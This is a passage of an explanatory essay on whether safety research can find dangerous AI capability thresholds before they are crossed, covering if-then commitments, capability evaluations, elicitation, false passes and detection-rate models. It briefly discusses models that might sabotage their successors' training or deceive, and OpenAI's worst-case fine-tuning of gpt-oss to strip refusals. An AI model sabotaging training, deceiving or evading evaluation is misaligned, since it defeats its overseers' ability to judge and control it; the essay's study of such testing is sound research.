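# Whether safety research can find dangerous capability thresholds, and how that knowledge changes the chance of a risky launch

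## What a capability threshold is, and what counts as a risky launch

Some abilities of AI systems become dangerous only above a certain level, called a dangerous capability threshold. For example, a system that can explain how a computer worm spreads does about as much harm as a textbook, but one that can find unknown flaws in well-defended networks and break in without help is dangerous. Since 2023 the companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") systems have written such thresholds into their safety policies, mostly for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. It is unsettled whether research can find a threshold before a system crosses it, and whether a company that knows the threshold is less likely to launch a dangerous system. The natural guess is that knowing it makes such a launch less likely, though some people expect the knowledge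 to come too late, and others think it could encourage a company to go closer to the threshold than it would have if it didn't know where the threshold was.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had a valuable upcoming model, Astra, and did not yet know whether it met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, reported preliminary evidence that it might. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had concluded that it did. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing each step.

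A developer may have a finished model without knowing whether it has passed a dangerous capability threshold, while a rival is a few weeks behind. If the model is dangerous, launching it may cause enormous harm. If it is harmless, waiting gives up the developer's lead for no benefit, perhaps to a less careful company. *Competitive pressure* is what a developer expects to lose to rivals by delaying or cancelling a launch. The developer can respond by *racing*, which means developing at full speed, or by *pacing*, which means holding development to the speed at which safety advances.

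### The danger threshold and the policy threshold

The *danger threshold* is the capability level beyond which launching a system with the safeguards then available carries an unacceptable chance of severe harm. It exists whether or not anyone has found it. The *policy threshold* is the capability level that a developer or regulator writes down as the trigger for stronger safeguards or a halt. Ideally the policy threshold is at or slightly below the danger threshold, but it may not be.

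OpenAI's written thresholds for biological weapons may not match the point at which a model becomes dangerous to launch. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives their wording in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating *known* biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous *novel* threat, or if it can complete the engineering work without human intervention. Read literally, neither description fits a model that does little for novices but greatly speeds up a trained expert's work on a known pathogen, though such a model might well be past the danger threshold. Conversely, if the firms that sell synthetic DNA became very good at refusing suspicious orders, a model could be "High"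 by the 2021 baseline and still be safe to launch.

A policy threshold can also change when someone redrafts it, even if nothing about biology has changed. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR quotes, the upper weapons threshold covered substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes. In version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the corresponding threshold covers systems that can replace the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

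A *launch* here means the public release of a system or its wide use inside the company that built it. The definition includes internal use because that has its own dangers. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for systems that could carry out sabotage, and the company expects it to apply first to models used inside AI companies, where they could tamper with the training of their successors. A *risky launch* is the launch of a system that is beyond the danger threshold, even if it causes no harm. Crossing a policy threshold does not by itself make a launch risky. OpenAI placed Astra past its Critical line and prepared stronger safeguards for the release, so whether the launch was risky depends on how well those safeguards work.

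### Capability and risk

Both of these thresholds describe what a system can do. A *risk threshold* instead sets a limit on how likely a harm of a given size may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

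Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic nearly that precisely, so Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds indirectly. The developer first decides how much risk is too much. It then works out how a capability could lead to harm, and at what capability level the estimated risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and launch decisions depend mainly on tests of whether the model has reached it. Some laws use a cruder measure, the amount of computation used in training. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations gets extra scrutiny. Koessler and colleagues accept this only as a first filter.

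Let *p*(*c*, *s*, *a*) be the chance of severe harm, over some fixed period, from a launched system with capability *c*, safeguards *s* and access *a* (how many people can use it, and who they are). Let *r* be the highest acceptable value of *p*. If *p* rises with *c*, the danger threshold is the value of *c* at which *p*(*c*, *s*, *a*) = *r*. People who disagree about the threshold may disagree about *p* or about *r*, and research can in principle settle only the disagreement about *p*. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to choose *r*.

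### Why the danger threshold moves

Since *s* and *a* are in the formula, the danger threshold moves when they do, even if the model stays exactly the same.

Better safeguards raise a capability threshold, and so do better-prepared institutions, which count here as safeguards outside the model. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, uses the image of a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the ladder is the money, expertise, materials and staff that actor can use to reach it. AI adds rungs, but actors start with different ladders, so the same model can leave a novice far below the gate and carry a well-equipped laboratory over it. A society raises the gate by screening DNA orders or patching its software quickly.

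Wider access can lower the danger threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives each malicious user a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If ten such users act independently, the yearly risk is about one in 10,000. With a thousand, it is about one in 100. If the acceptable level is one in 1,000, the same model is below the threshold in a restricted release and above it in an open one. Access also helps defenders, who can use a model to find and repair flaws before attackers reach them, so this doesn't mean every model should be restricted. The net effect depends on who gets the system first and how quickly they can act.

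The threshold can also fall after a launch. If someone publishes a reliable way round a model's refusals, *s* immediately gets worse, and a launch that was acceptable a month earlier may no longer be. Anthropic says in its policy that it expects to keep meeting its own standard for weapons safeguards, but cannot guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

### Carlsmith's safety range and capability frontier

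The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, offers a useful simple model in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025). He places AI systems on a single line according to their power. A developer's *capability frontier* is the most powerful system it has developed or deployed so far. Its *safety range* extends up to the most powerful system it could develop or deploy safely. The task is to keep the frontier within the safety range. For launches, the top of that range is the danger threshold.

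Three factors determine whether a developer manages this. Safety progress extends the range, for instance by improving control over what an AI system tries to do or by making the world more resistant to attack. Risk evaluation tracks where the range ends and where the frontier is, and forecasts where the next step would put them. Capability restraint is the ability to stop or steer when the next step would leave the range. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave with patches of slime that release poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a flashlight, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the slime is gone.

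*Threshold research* is safety research that aims to show where a danger threshold lies or how near a system is to it. It helps developers see the danger but doesn't itself remove the danger or restrain anyone, so its effect on launches is an open question. A developer who sees the danger clearly may stop in time, or may move faster because the way ahead now looks manageable. The research can also contribute to making systems safer and to restraint. Carlsmith notes that making systems safe and understanding when they are safe are closely tied, and suggests in a later essay, *AI for AI safety*, that better forecasts could make individual developers more cautious.

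Carlsmith acknowledges that this picture is simplified. Capability has many dimensions, so a system can be well past the dangerous level in hacking and far below it in biology. He mainly has in mind loss of human control over AI, though he thinks the model extends to other risks. The word "could" is also ambiguous. The most capable system a company could launch safely if every employee followed best practice may be much more capable than any it could launch safely with its actual staff, deadlines and habits. The lower level is the one that matters for risky launches. Each developer also has its own range and its own frontier, so one careful company does not keep the others out of the dangerous region.

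### Three things a developer might know

"Knowing how dangerous a model is" can mean at least three different things.

To know where the danger threshold lies, a developer mostly needs to know about the world outside the laboratory: who would misuse a system, what stops them now, and which safeguards would catch them. The developer could know all of this and still be unsure how capable its own model is.

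A developer has to test its model to know how near it is to that threshold. A *capability evaluation* tests what a system can do, to judge whether it has reached a policy threshold. A test of dangerous capability needs more than a high score. CSIS says it should specify the harmful outcome, the actor and what that actor already has, the bottleneck that the model removes, and the human work and physical obstacles that remain. Results also vary with the prompts, the tools, the time allowed and the tester's skill, so testers work on *elicitation*, which means drawing out the system's best performance. Poor elicitation can produce a *false pass*, a result that places a dangerous system below the threshold. One protection is a *safety margin*, a gap that the developer keeps between the measured capability and its estimate of the danger threshold.

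OpenAI's doubts about Astra in August were of this kind. The Critical threshold was already defined, and the company was trying to determine whether Astra was above or below it. Testing Astra's capabilities could not show whether the danger begins at that threshold.

How close rivals are also matters. It doesn't directly affect whether a given model is dangerous, but it changes how much a developer stands to lose by waiting. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes "burning a lead", where a developer that is ahead slows down and uses the time for safety work. The developer has only as much time as its lead provides, so it needs some idea of how big the lead is.

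Capability is hard to measure. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from December, covers an OpenAI proposal for shared capability limits across the industry. OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts what comes next in a text, and on other evaluations. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI has published.

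### The system in use and the next step up

A launch decision concerns the risk of having a particular system in use. A developer also faces the risk of training a more capable system, possibly with the current one's help. Holding back a launch does little to reduce this second risk if the developer continues training internally.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research mainly concerns how quickly a model could help produce more capable ones. The company will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include such automation. It defines dramatic acceleration as a doubling of the rate of progress. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale, a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). A model that behaves well in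 use could therefore still push its developer past the next danger threshold before anyone had studied it.

A safe launch also does not rule out a later catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that catastrophic risks from AI are not "one-shot" and could arise at many stages, including long after the first human-level system exists.

### What developers' safety frameworks contain

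Developers put their policy thresholds in documents called safety frameworks. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with one. The frameworks usually contain if-then commitments, in which the developer promises to have named safeguards in place or delay the launch if a system shows a named capability. All twelve frameworks had some safeguards for deployed models. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a deployment, eight had conditions for halting development, and only seven addressed elicitation. The frameworks are no longer purely voluntary, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one that describes how they define and assess their thresholds.

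In the version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that METR examined, models at the "High" capability level need adequate safeguards before deployment. Models at the "Critical" level also need them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company is revising the framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews as a model moves from research to internal use to external release. At each stage, the company judges whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. The version of Google DeepMind's framework that METR read defined "Critical Capability Levels", each the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path.

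*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains a sensible standard for how exact risk thresholds should be: different evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on a model. Anthropic's current policy falls short of this. The company acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Instead, it asks for a strong argument that the system is safe, and it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months with its evidence and reasoning.

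The policy also distinguishes what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations if its rivals don't. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company may therefore go ahead when the risk from the industry's systems is high, partly on the ground that its own systems add little to the risk other companies' systems pose anyway. When it does, it must set out what it knows about its competitors' capabilities and safeguards, and how the comparison affected its judgement.

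## The case that research can find thresholds in time to prevent risky launches

People who think threshold research can prevent risky launches usually start with why a company would make one. Hardly any company wants to cause a catastrophe, so one that launched a catastrophic system probably either thought it was safe, or knew about the danger and expected a rival to launch something just as bad. A reliable test would remove the first reason. It could also weaken the second, if it was specific enough for companies to agree in advance how to respond to a bad result.

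In 2023 Beth Barnes's organisation METR, then called ARC Evals, turned this reasoning into a proposal, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. A developer would state which capabilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and which test results would make it stop deploying its systems or training stronger ones until those protections improve. *RSPs are pauses done right*, a defence of the idea, calls it "evaluation-gated scaling". Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, later wrote a detailed introduction to it, the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

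### From a path to harm to a test

The method begins by describing a way AI could lead to harm. Karnofsky's main example is a would-be terrorist with a college education and no specialist training. An expert could probably make some chemical or biological weapons on a modest budget, and could perhaps remotely coach a novice through the work. Few people have that expertise, and very few of them want to make such weapons. An AI system that could coach novices would remove this protection.

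The next step is to name the capability that the path depends on, which Karnofsky calls a *tripwire*. Here the tripwire is the ability to advise such a person well enough to give him a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky suggests figures of perhaps $50,000, six months, and a chance of success above 10%.

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, sets a fairly high bar for tripwires. He looks for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. Protections against the threat must also be hard to put in place, because developers can adopt easy ones now. Large-scale fraud may not qualify, since banks could improve their defences after the first incidents. The capability should also be one that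 might arrive fairly soon, and its description should be clear enough to guide the design of a test.

Karnofsky proposes six tripwires. Two concern weapons (coaching novices and strengthening state programmes) and two concern cyberattacks (raising a middling state to the level of the best intelligence services, and greatly speeding up the discovery of software flaws). The last two are much cheaper mass persuasion and the automation of AI research. He thought the case for the cyber tripwires was probably weaker than for some of the others, but OpenAI's Astra reached a Critical threshold in cybersecurity less than two years later.

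Then the developer needs a test. Ideally, testers would ask novices with a laboratory and the AI system to make the weapon, and compare them with a control group that had only textbooks and a search engine. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers look for substitutes. Volunteers can attempt the hardest steps with a harmless organism that is similarly difficult to work with. A human expert can also stand in for the AI system and answer novices' questions over chat. These sessions show where advice helps most, and their transcripts can be used to build quicker tests. The cheapest option is a set of questions about chemistry and biology.

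Karnofsky calls the hardest test that someone could actually run a *limit eval*. As a precedent, he cites the Nth Country Experiment, in which an American weapons laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear bomb without classified information. A model that does well on a limit eval might still be harmless in practice, but no harder test would be available to show that, so he thinks the developer should act as if the model may well have the dangerous capability.

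Cheap tests are useful for ruling a capability out. If coaching a novice through making a weapon requires being able to answer certain questions, a model that can't answer them can't do the coaching. A good score proves much less, since answering the questions is far easier than coaching. A developer can therefore learn that its model is safely below the danger threshold, without knowing exactly where that threshold is, by showing that the model fails at something easier that the dangerous task requires.

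A failed test is reassuring only if the model really cannot do the task. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies that trail the leading AI developers, asks testers to try as hard as a malicious actor who had stolen the model might. They would retrain it to attempt harmful tasks, find the best prompts and connect it to useful tools. Testers can also correct a model's mistakes as it works to see how close it was to succeeding. It was close if it then finishes the task, but probably not if it runs into several new problems.

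### Setting the line, testing again and acting

The tripwire is in effect a written estimate of the danger threshold. Karnofsky advises developers to act when tests suggest that a model is near the tripwire, without waiting for proof that the model has reached it. The policy threshold is then the test result that triggers action, set a safety margin below the tripwire.

The developer repeats the tests as its models improve. Once a model reaches the policy threshold, the example commitment in the Carnegie Endowment paper requires two protections. The developer must reliably prevent even determined users from getting the dangerous advice, and it must make terrorists very unlikely to obtain the model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with the weights can run the model and train away its refusals. A developer that can't provide both protections should not deploy the model or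 even store it, so it would probably have to pause development before a model reached the threshold.

### Forecasting the crossing

Protections can take years to build, so a developer also needs to know when a future model will require them. METR's template uses scaling laws to predict this. A *scaling law* is a consistent relationship between the amount of computation used to train a model and the model's performance. Researchers fit it to models they have already trained, then extend it to estimate the performance of larger ones.

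Suppose the scores of a company's models on a test of laboratory knowledge rise by ten points each time the company quadruples its training computation. Its current model scores 40, and it regards 60 as the point where danger becomes plausible. If the trend holds, a model will reach 60 after two more quadruplings, at sixteen times the present computation. If the company knows when its new data centres will open, it can estimate roughly when that will happen.

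Before each larger training run, the developer would write a *safety case*, a structured argument that the next model will not cross a dangerous threshold without the necessary protections. The evidence would include test results, scaling laws and transcripts of the model at work, and an outside organisation would have to approve the argument. The developer would repeat the full tests after every fourfold increase in effective computation, which also counts gains from better algorithms. It would also repeat them at least every six months, because better tools and prompts can improve a model without retraining. In the example, the company would test a model scoring about 50 before it had one scoring 60. If it could not confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security matched the model's capabilities, it would halt frontier development until it could.

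Under the template, the developer also publishes two kinds of score. If a model scores below the *early warning threshold*, the developer is confident that it lacks the dangerous capability. The *hazardous capability indicator* is the developer's best estimate of what a model with the capability would score. If a model scores between the two, the developer doesn't know whether it has the capability and needs to run the expensive tests.

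A scaling law forecasts a test score, but the link between that score and real danger has to come from the earlier work on paths to harm. Companies behind the frontier have an advantage because they can compare their models with stronger ones that others have already tested. The leading company has no stronger model to compare with, and METR cautions that the later measures in its template may not be adequate for the most advanced developers.

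### How long a crossing might go unnoticed

Even with good forecasts, a test shows only what testers got a model to do. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models the consequences mathematically. It places danger on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in its examples. A system has a true level, *y*, which testers cannot see. Their estimate, *ŷ*, is the highest level any test has detected.

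The model assumes that tests above a system's true level always come back negative, so there are no false alarms. Tests below that level can miss the capability. The estimate *ŷ* is therefore a lower bound on how dangerous the system is.

How far behind the estimate falls depends on the *test sensitivity*, *k*, the rate at which tests detect danger around a given level. Let *d* be the danger threshold. For a crossing to go unnoticed, every test between *d* and the system's true level must miss it. The chance of that is

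*P*(unnoticed) = *e*<sup>−*A*</sup>

where *A* is the total sensitivity of the tests in that stretch (the integral of *k* from *d* to *y*). If *k* is constant, *A* is simply *k* × (*y* − *d*). Just after the crossing, *A* is close to zero and the testers almost certainly haven't noticed. The chance of detection grows as the system moves further past the threshold, and it grows faster with better tests.

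In the main example, the threshold is 5 and systems gain one level per time step. Bova and colleagues compare strong testing with weak testing that is a quarter as sensitive. Setting *k* to 2 and 0.5 reproduces their results. They then lower the sensitivity to 0.1 above level 6, as might happen if nobody had paid for harder tests.

| Testing | Average delay when testers detect the crossing | Chance of missing it altogether |
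|---|---|---|
| Strong throughout | 0.5 steps | close to 0 |
| Weak throughout | 1.5 steps | just under 0.1 |
| Strong, but sparse above level 6 | just under 0.5 steps | about 0.1 |
| Weak, and sparse above level 6 | 1.27 steps | 0.4 |

The 0.4 in the last row comes from adding up the sensitivity above the threshold. One level at 0.5 and four at 0.1 give *A* = 0.9, and *e*<sup>−0.9</sup> is about 0.41. The average delay in that row is shorter than with weak testing throughout, even though the testing is worse, because many of the late detections have become misses, which don't count towards the average. A developer that looked only at how quickly it had caught past crossings could overestimate how good its testing is.

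The formula also shows how much a safety margin helps. Suppose a developer acts as soon as a test shows a system within one level of the danger threshold. With strong testing, the chance that the system reaches the threshold without a test first showing this is *e*<sup>−2</sup>, or about 14%. With weak testing it is *e*<sup>−0.5</sup>, or about 61%, and the developer would need a margin of four levels to lower it to 14%. So a developer with weak tests can compensate by stopping much earlier, though that gives up more of the model's benefits.

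Bova and colleagues recommend spreading a limited budget between tests near the estimated current capability level and tests of more severe dangers. A developer will not see its models approaching a threshold if it tests only around that threshold, and it may have no suitable tests ready when capability jumps if it tests only near the current level. They also find that a developer that starts late must do more work in less time, with less knowledge of the trend.

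The result that money and effort can shorten the delay is encouraging for supporters of threshold research, but the numbers are only illustrations. Nobody has measured *k* for real tests, and Bova and colleagues left a full case study to later work because *k* is so hard to infer.

### Why a promise made in advance should help

A developer that detects the danger in time still has to wait, perhaps while a rival catches up. Suppose two companies would each hold back a dangerous model if the other did the same. Without an agreement, each has to guess what the other will do, and a company that wrongly expects its rival to wait loses its lead. If both have promised to stop at the same capability and can see each other's test results, each can expect the other to stop there too, so it is much less likely to lose its lead by waiting.

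Such promises may be easier to get early, when people still disagree about how near the danger is. People who think it is decades away expect the promises to require little more than some tests, while those who think it is imminent expect real protections soon. METR designed its proposal to appeal to both groups, since development would halt if dangerous capabilities appeared and continue if they did not, provided the tests were accurate enough.

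A commitment also gives a company a reason to prepare. If it expects to reach the tripwire in two years, it knows how long its security team has to get ready. The Carnegie Endowment paper quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next safety level. Karnofsky hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to build strong safeguards because they can't launch their best models without them.

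One worry is that careful companies will stop while careless ones continue. In 2023, METR proposed an escape clause that would let a developer continue if it believed the risk from its rivals was unacceptably high and had tried everything else, including pressing hard for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own development was no longer safe. Karnofsky suggests a similar clause for when a developer outside the agreement is close to building more capable models.

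The clause protects careful companies, but it also weakens the assurance the promise was meant to give. If everyone may continue once one company does, each has to guess again whether the others will stop. This is one reason neither METR nor Karnofsky thought voluntary promises would be enough. Both saw them as practice for regulation, and Karnofsky expected that international coordination would probably be needed too. *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* extends the idea to a treaty, arguing that states that signed would want to check on one another, though a sceptical reader asked how they would do it.

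### Bostrom's pause between building and launching

Most of this work takes place before the dangerous system exists. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that safety may advance fastest just after the system is built, and he calls this rapid progress a "safety windfall". Until the system exists, researchers can study only weaker predecessors and guess which findings will carry over. Once they have it, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help with the research.

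Bostrom expects safety research to progress very rapidly for some weeks or months, then fairly fast for about a year. Once the easy problems are gone, progress returns to roughly its old rate for several years and then becomes very slow. Waiting is therefore most valuable immediately after the system is built and before its full deployment, so he favors building it quickly and deploying it slowly. For many of the settings he tries, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years.

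In one version of his model, the developer doesn't know how dangerous its system is and uses tests to decide when to launch. The chance of catastrophe could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely, with an average of 50%. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk. If the developer ran one test before doing any safety work, a pass would lower the average to about 20% and a failure would raise it to about 80%. That is a large change for one crude test, but a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe would still pass four times out of five.

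In Bostrom's model, the best policy is for the developer to launch early if its system keeps passing tests and wait if it keeps failing, with no fixed launch date. Threshold research can therefore bring a launch forward as well as delay it, and it is useful in both cases. Bostrom adds that the value of testing depends crucially on whether decision-makers let the results affect the launch.

His view of acceptable risk is much more permissive than most. He considers only the interests of people alive now, who will nearly all die within decades unless superintelligence transforms medicine. In his simplest model, a successful launch raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, so launching is better than never launching as long as the chance of extinction is below 97%. When he adds the option of waiting, it is often the better choice. If the initial risk is 20% and safety work halves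 it every year, the best time to launch under his formula is after about two and a half years, with a 3.4% chance of killing everyone. Many people would call that a risky launch, but one can accept his claim about when safety work is most productive without accepting that level of risk.

Bostrom's advice also conflicts with part of METR's method. METR's template would stop a developer from training a model it couldn't secure, while Bostrom would often have the developer build the system quickly and pause afterwards. A pause at that point wouldn't prevent theft during development. It is also hard to prevent wide internal use of a system while relying on it for safety research. Bostrom thinks the leading developer's lead is currently a few months at most, which might cover the first burst of progress but probably not the year after it.

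### What the case assumes

The method works only for dangers someone has thought of. Karnofsky accepts that the most important risks may be ones nobody is studying, and that tripwires are poorly suited to harms that build up through many small incidents. His partial answer is that some protections, such as strong security for model weights, help against many dangers.

The tests could miss a dangerous capability unless the easy tasks are real prerequisites for it and the elicitation is thorough. Constant false alarms would also be a problem, because companies would stop taking them seriously. METR acknowledged in 2023 that nobody could be sure of building tests that avoided both problems.

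Between tests, a model's capability has to grow by less than the safety margin, which is the gap between the policy threshold and the danger threshold. If it grows by more than that in six months, or from a fourfold increase in computation, the model can cross both thresholds before anyone tests it again. The margin also has to cover any capability the tests miss.

The safeguards then have to be ready before the developer becomes unwilling or unable to wait. For a system that could cause human extinction, METR thought the necessary protections might require major scientific advances, and that a policy might have to commit the developer to an indefinite pause. A company with a lead of a few months cannot pause indefinitely on its own.

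Finally, people have to respect a threshold when they reach it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* lists promises that someone might have written in 2020, such as pausing if AI systems showed what looked like deceptive behaviour, and argues that models have since crossed or nearly crossed all of those thresholds. The promises were hypothetical, so nobody broke them, but the exercise suggests that a threshold that looks alarming in advance may seem less so once a profitable product is about to cross it. Karnofsky himself warned in 2024 that if extremely dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years, if-then commitments might not be developed enough to contain them.

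## The case that a threshold cannot be found before it is crossed

If-then commitments depend on a test that gives warning before a model becomes dangerous, and there are four main reasons to doubt that anyone can build one. Testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do. There may be no definite threshold to find. A model may go from well below the threshold to above it between one test and the next. And if a model has bad aims, the danger may depend on what it tends to do, which tests of its abilities don't measure. Answering one of these objections does little to answer the others.

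### A failed test does not prove inability

An AI model that fails a task might succeed with different instructions, better tools or more time. Its test result is therefore a lower bound on its capability, as in Bova and colleagues' model, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 show how far the bound can fall below the true level.

The most systematic of these comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models from Anthropic and OpenAI use many more *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, than testers usually allow. A model that was running out of memory could summarise its earlier work and carry on, and it could submit up to 999 answers to each task. In half the runs, it was told after each submission whether the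 answer was right.

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
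| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two tests varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points when they were told whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they weren't. Most real work doesn't provide this feedback on each attempt, but hacking often does, because attackers can usually tell whether they have got in.

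Models do much better on hacking tests when they can use more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports each model's *time horizon*, defined here as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security firm Irregular, found that about 8% of the tasks went unsolved until the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a policy threshold.

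Older models gained little from a larger token budget because they lost track of what they were doing. Newer models gain more, a change that AISI dates to about November 2025 for cyber tasks. So a token limit that was high enough for one generation of models can produce a false pass in the next, even if the testers change nothing. A larger budget doesn't always help, though. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model gained almost nothing from a much larger budget on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges.

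The *scaffold*, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, also matters. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three scaffolds on the same general-assistant tasks. Excluding runs spoiled by a software fault, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher on the harder tasks with the best scaffold than with the worst. Some of that gap may come from tools, since the simplest scaffold had a different set. For GPT-5.5 the gap was only about 6 points. Before the experiment, Starace had published a prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results went against it.

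The best reply is that testers only need to get about as far as a real attacker would, which is the standard in METR's template. OpenAI tried this before it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled adversary with millions of dollars to spend on computing. They trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. In biology, the retrained model did slightly better than OpenAI's o3 on one of the company's own tests and worse on the rest. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" threshold, so the comparison supported releasing gpt-oss.

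Comparing gpt-oss with o3 is sensible because it is easier than measuring one model against an unknown danger threshold. But if OpenAI was wrong about how dangerous o3 is, it was probably wrong about gpt-oss as well.

Other precautions take fewer resources. AISI checks whether a model is still solving new tasks as its budget grows. If it is, AISI treats the result as only a lower bound. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends small trials in which people step in when a model gets stuck on something irrelevant, such as a CAPTCHA.

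It's unclear when testers have done enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that some further improvement is always possible, and that a technique discovered after launch could show that a model was released without sufficient safeguards. A company that runs a model on its own servers can respond by adding safeguards. It can't do that for a model people have already downloaded, so passing the tests should count for less when a model will be released for download.

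### There may be no single line

The danger threshold depends on safeguards and access. Critics can go further and argue that if it differs for every attacker and target, there is no single threshold for research to find.

Suppose a model succeeds in one break-in out of twenty. If the target allows unlimited attempts, an attacker who makes twenty independent tries has a 64% chance of getting in (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>). If the target locks the attacker out after one failure, the chance is 5%. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction between targets that can be tried again from scratch and targets that change after each attempt in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*. They also found that eight hours of computing on one advanced chip could raise a freely available model's score on a set of beginners' hacking puzzles by more than 40% of its starting value.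 Some of the methods they tested depend on repeated attempts and would help much less against a target that reacts.

Falling token prices could also push a model past the danger threshold a year after launch. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results with large token budgets show what well-funded attackers could do, while results with small budgets show what everyone else could do. As tokens get cheaper, poorer attackers can afford what only well-funded ones could before.

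To do serious damage, a model may also need to combine different skills, such as finding a flaw in a network and planning a long attack. A developer that tests each skill separately could find nothing alarming in a model that is dangerous because it is fairly good at all of them.

A developer can still set a cautious policy threshold by estimating where danger begins under each plausible combination of attacker, target and safeguards, and choosing a score below the lowest estimate. For example, if danger begins at 70 when targets are well defended and at 50 when they are not, a threshold of 45 is safe even if the developer doesn't know how well defended they are.

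The cautious line will hold back or restrict some models between 45 and 70 that would have done no harm. That may be acceptable for a range of 50 to 70. If the range were 10 to 70, the line might fall below models already on sale, and I doubt many companies would withdraw them. They would be more likely to decide that the lowest estimate was too pessimistic. Limiting the launch to vetted security teams would narrow the range by ruling out many of the worst cases.

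### Capability may jump between tests

Whether a safety margin lasts from one test to the next depends partly on how abilities appear, which researchers have debated since 2022.

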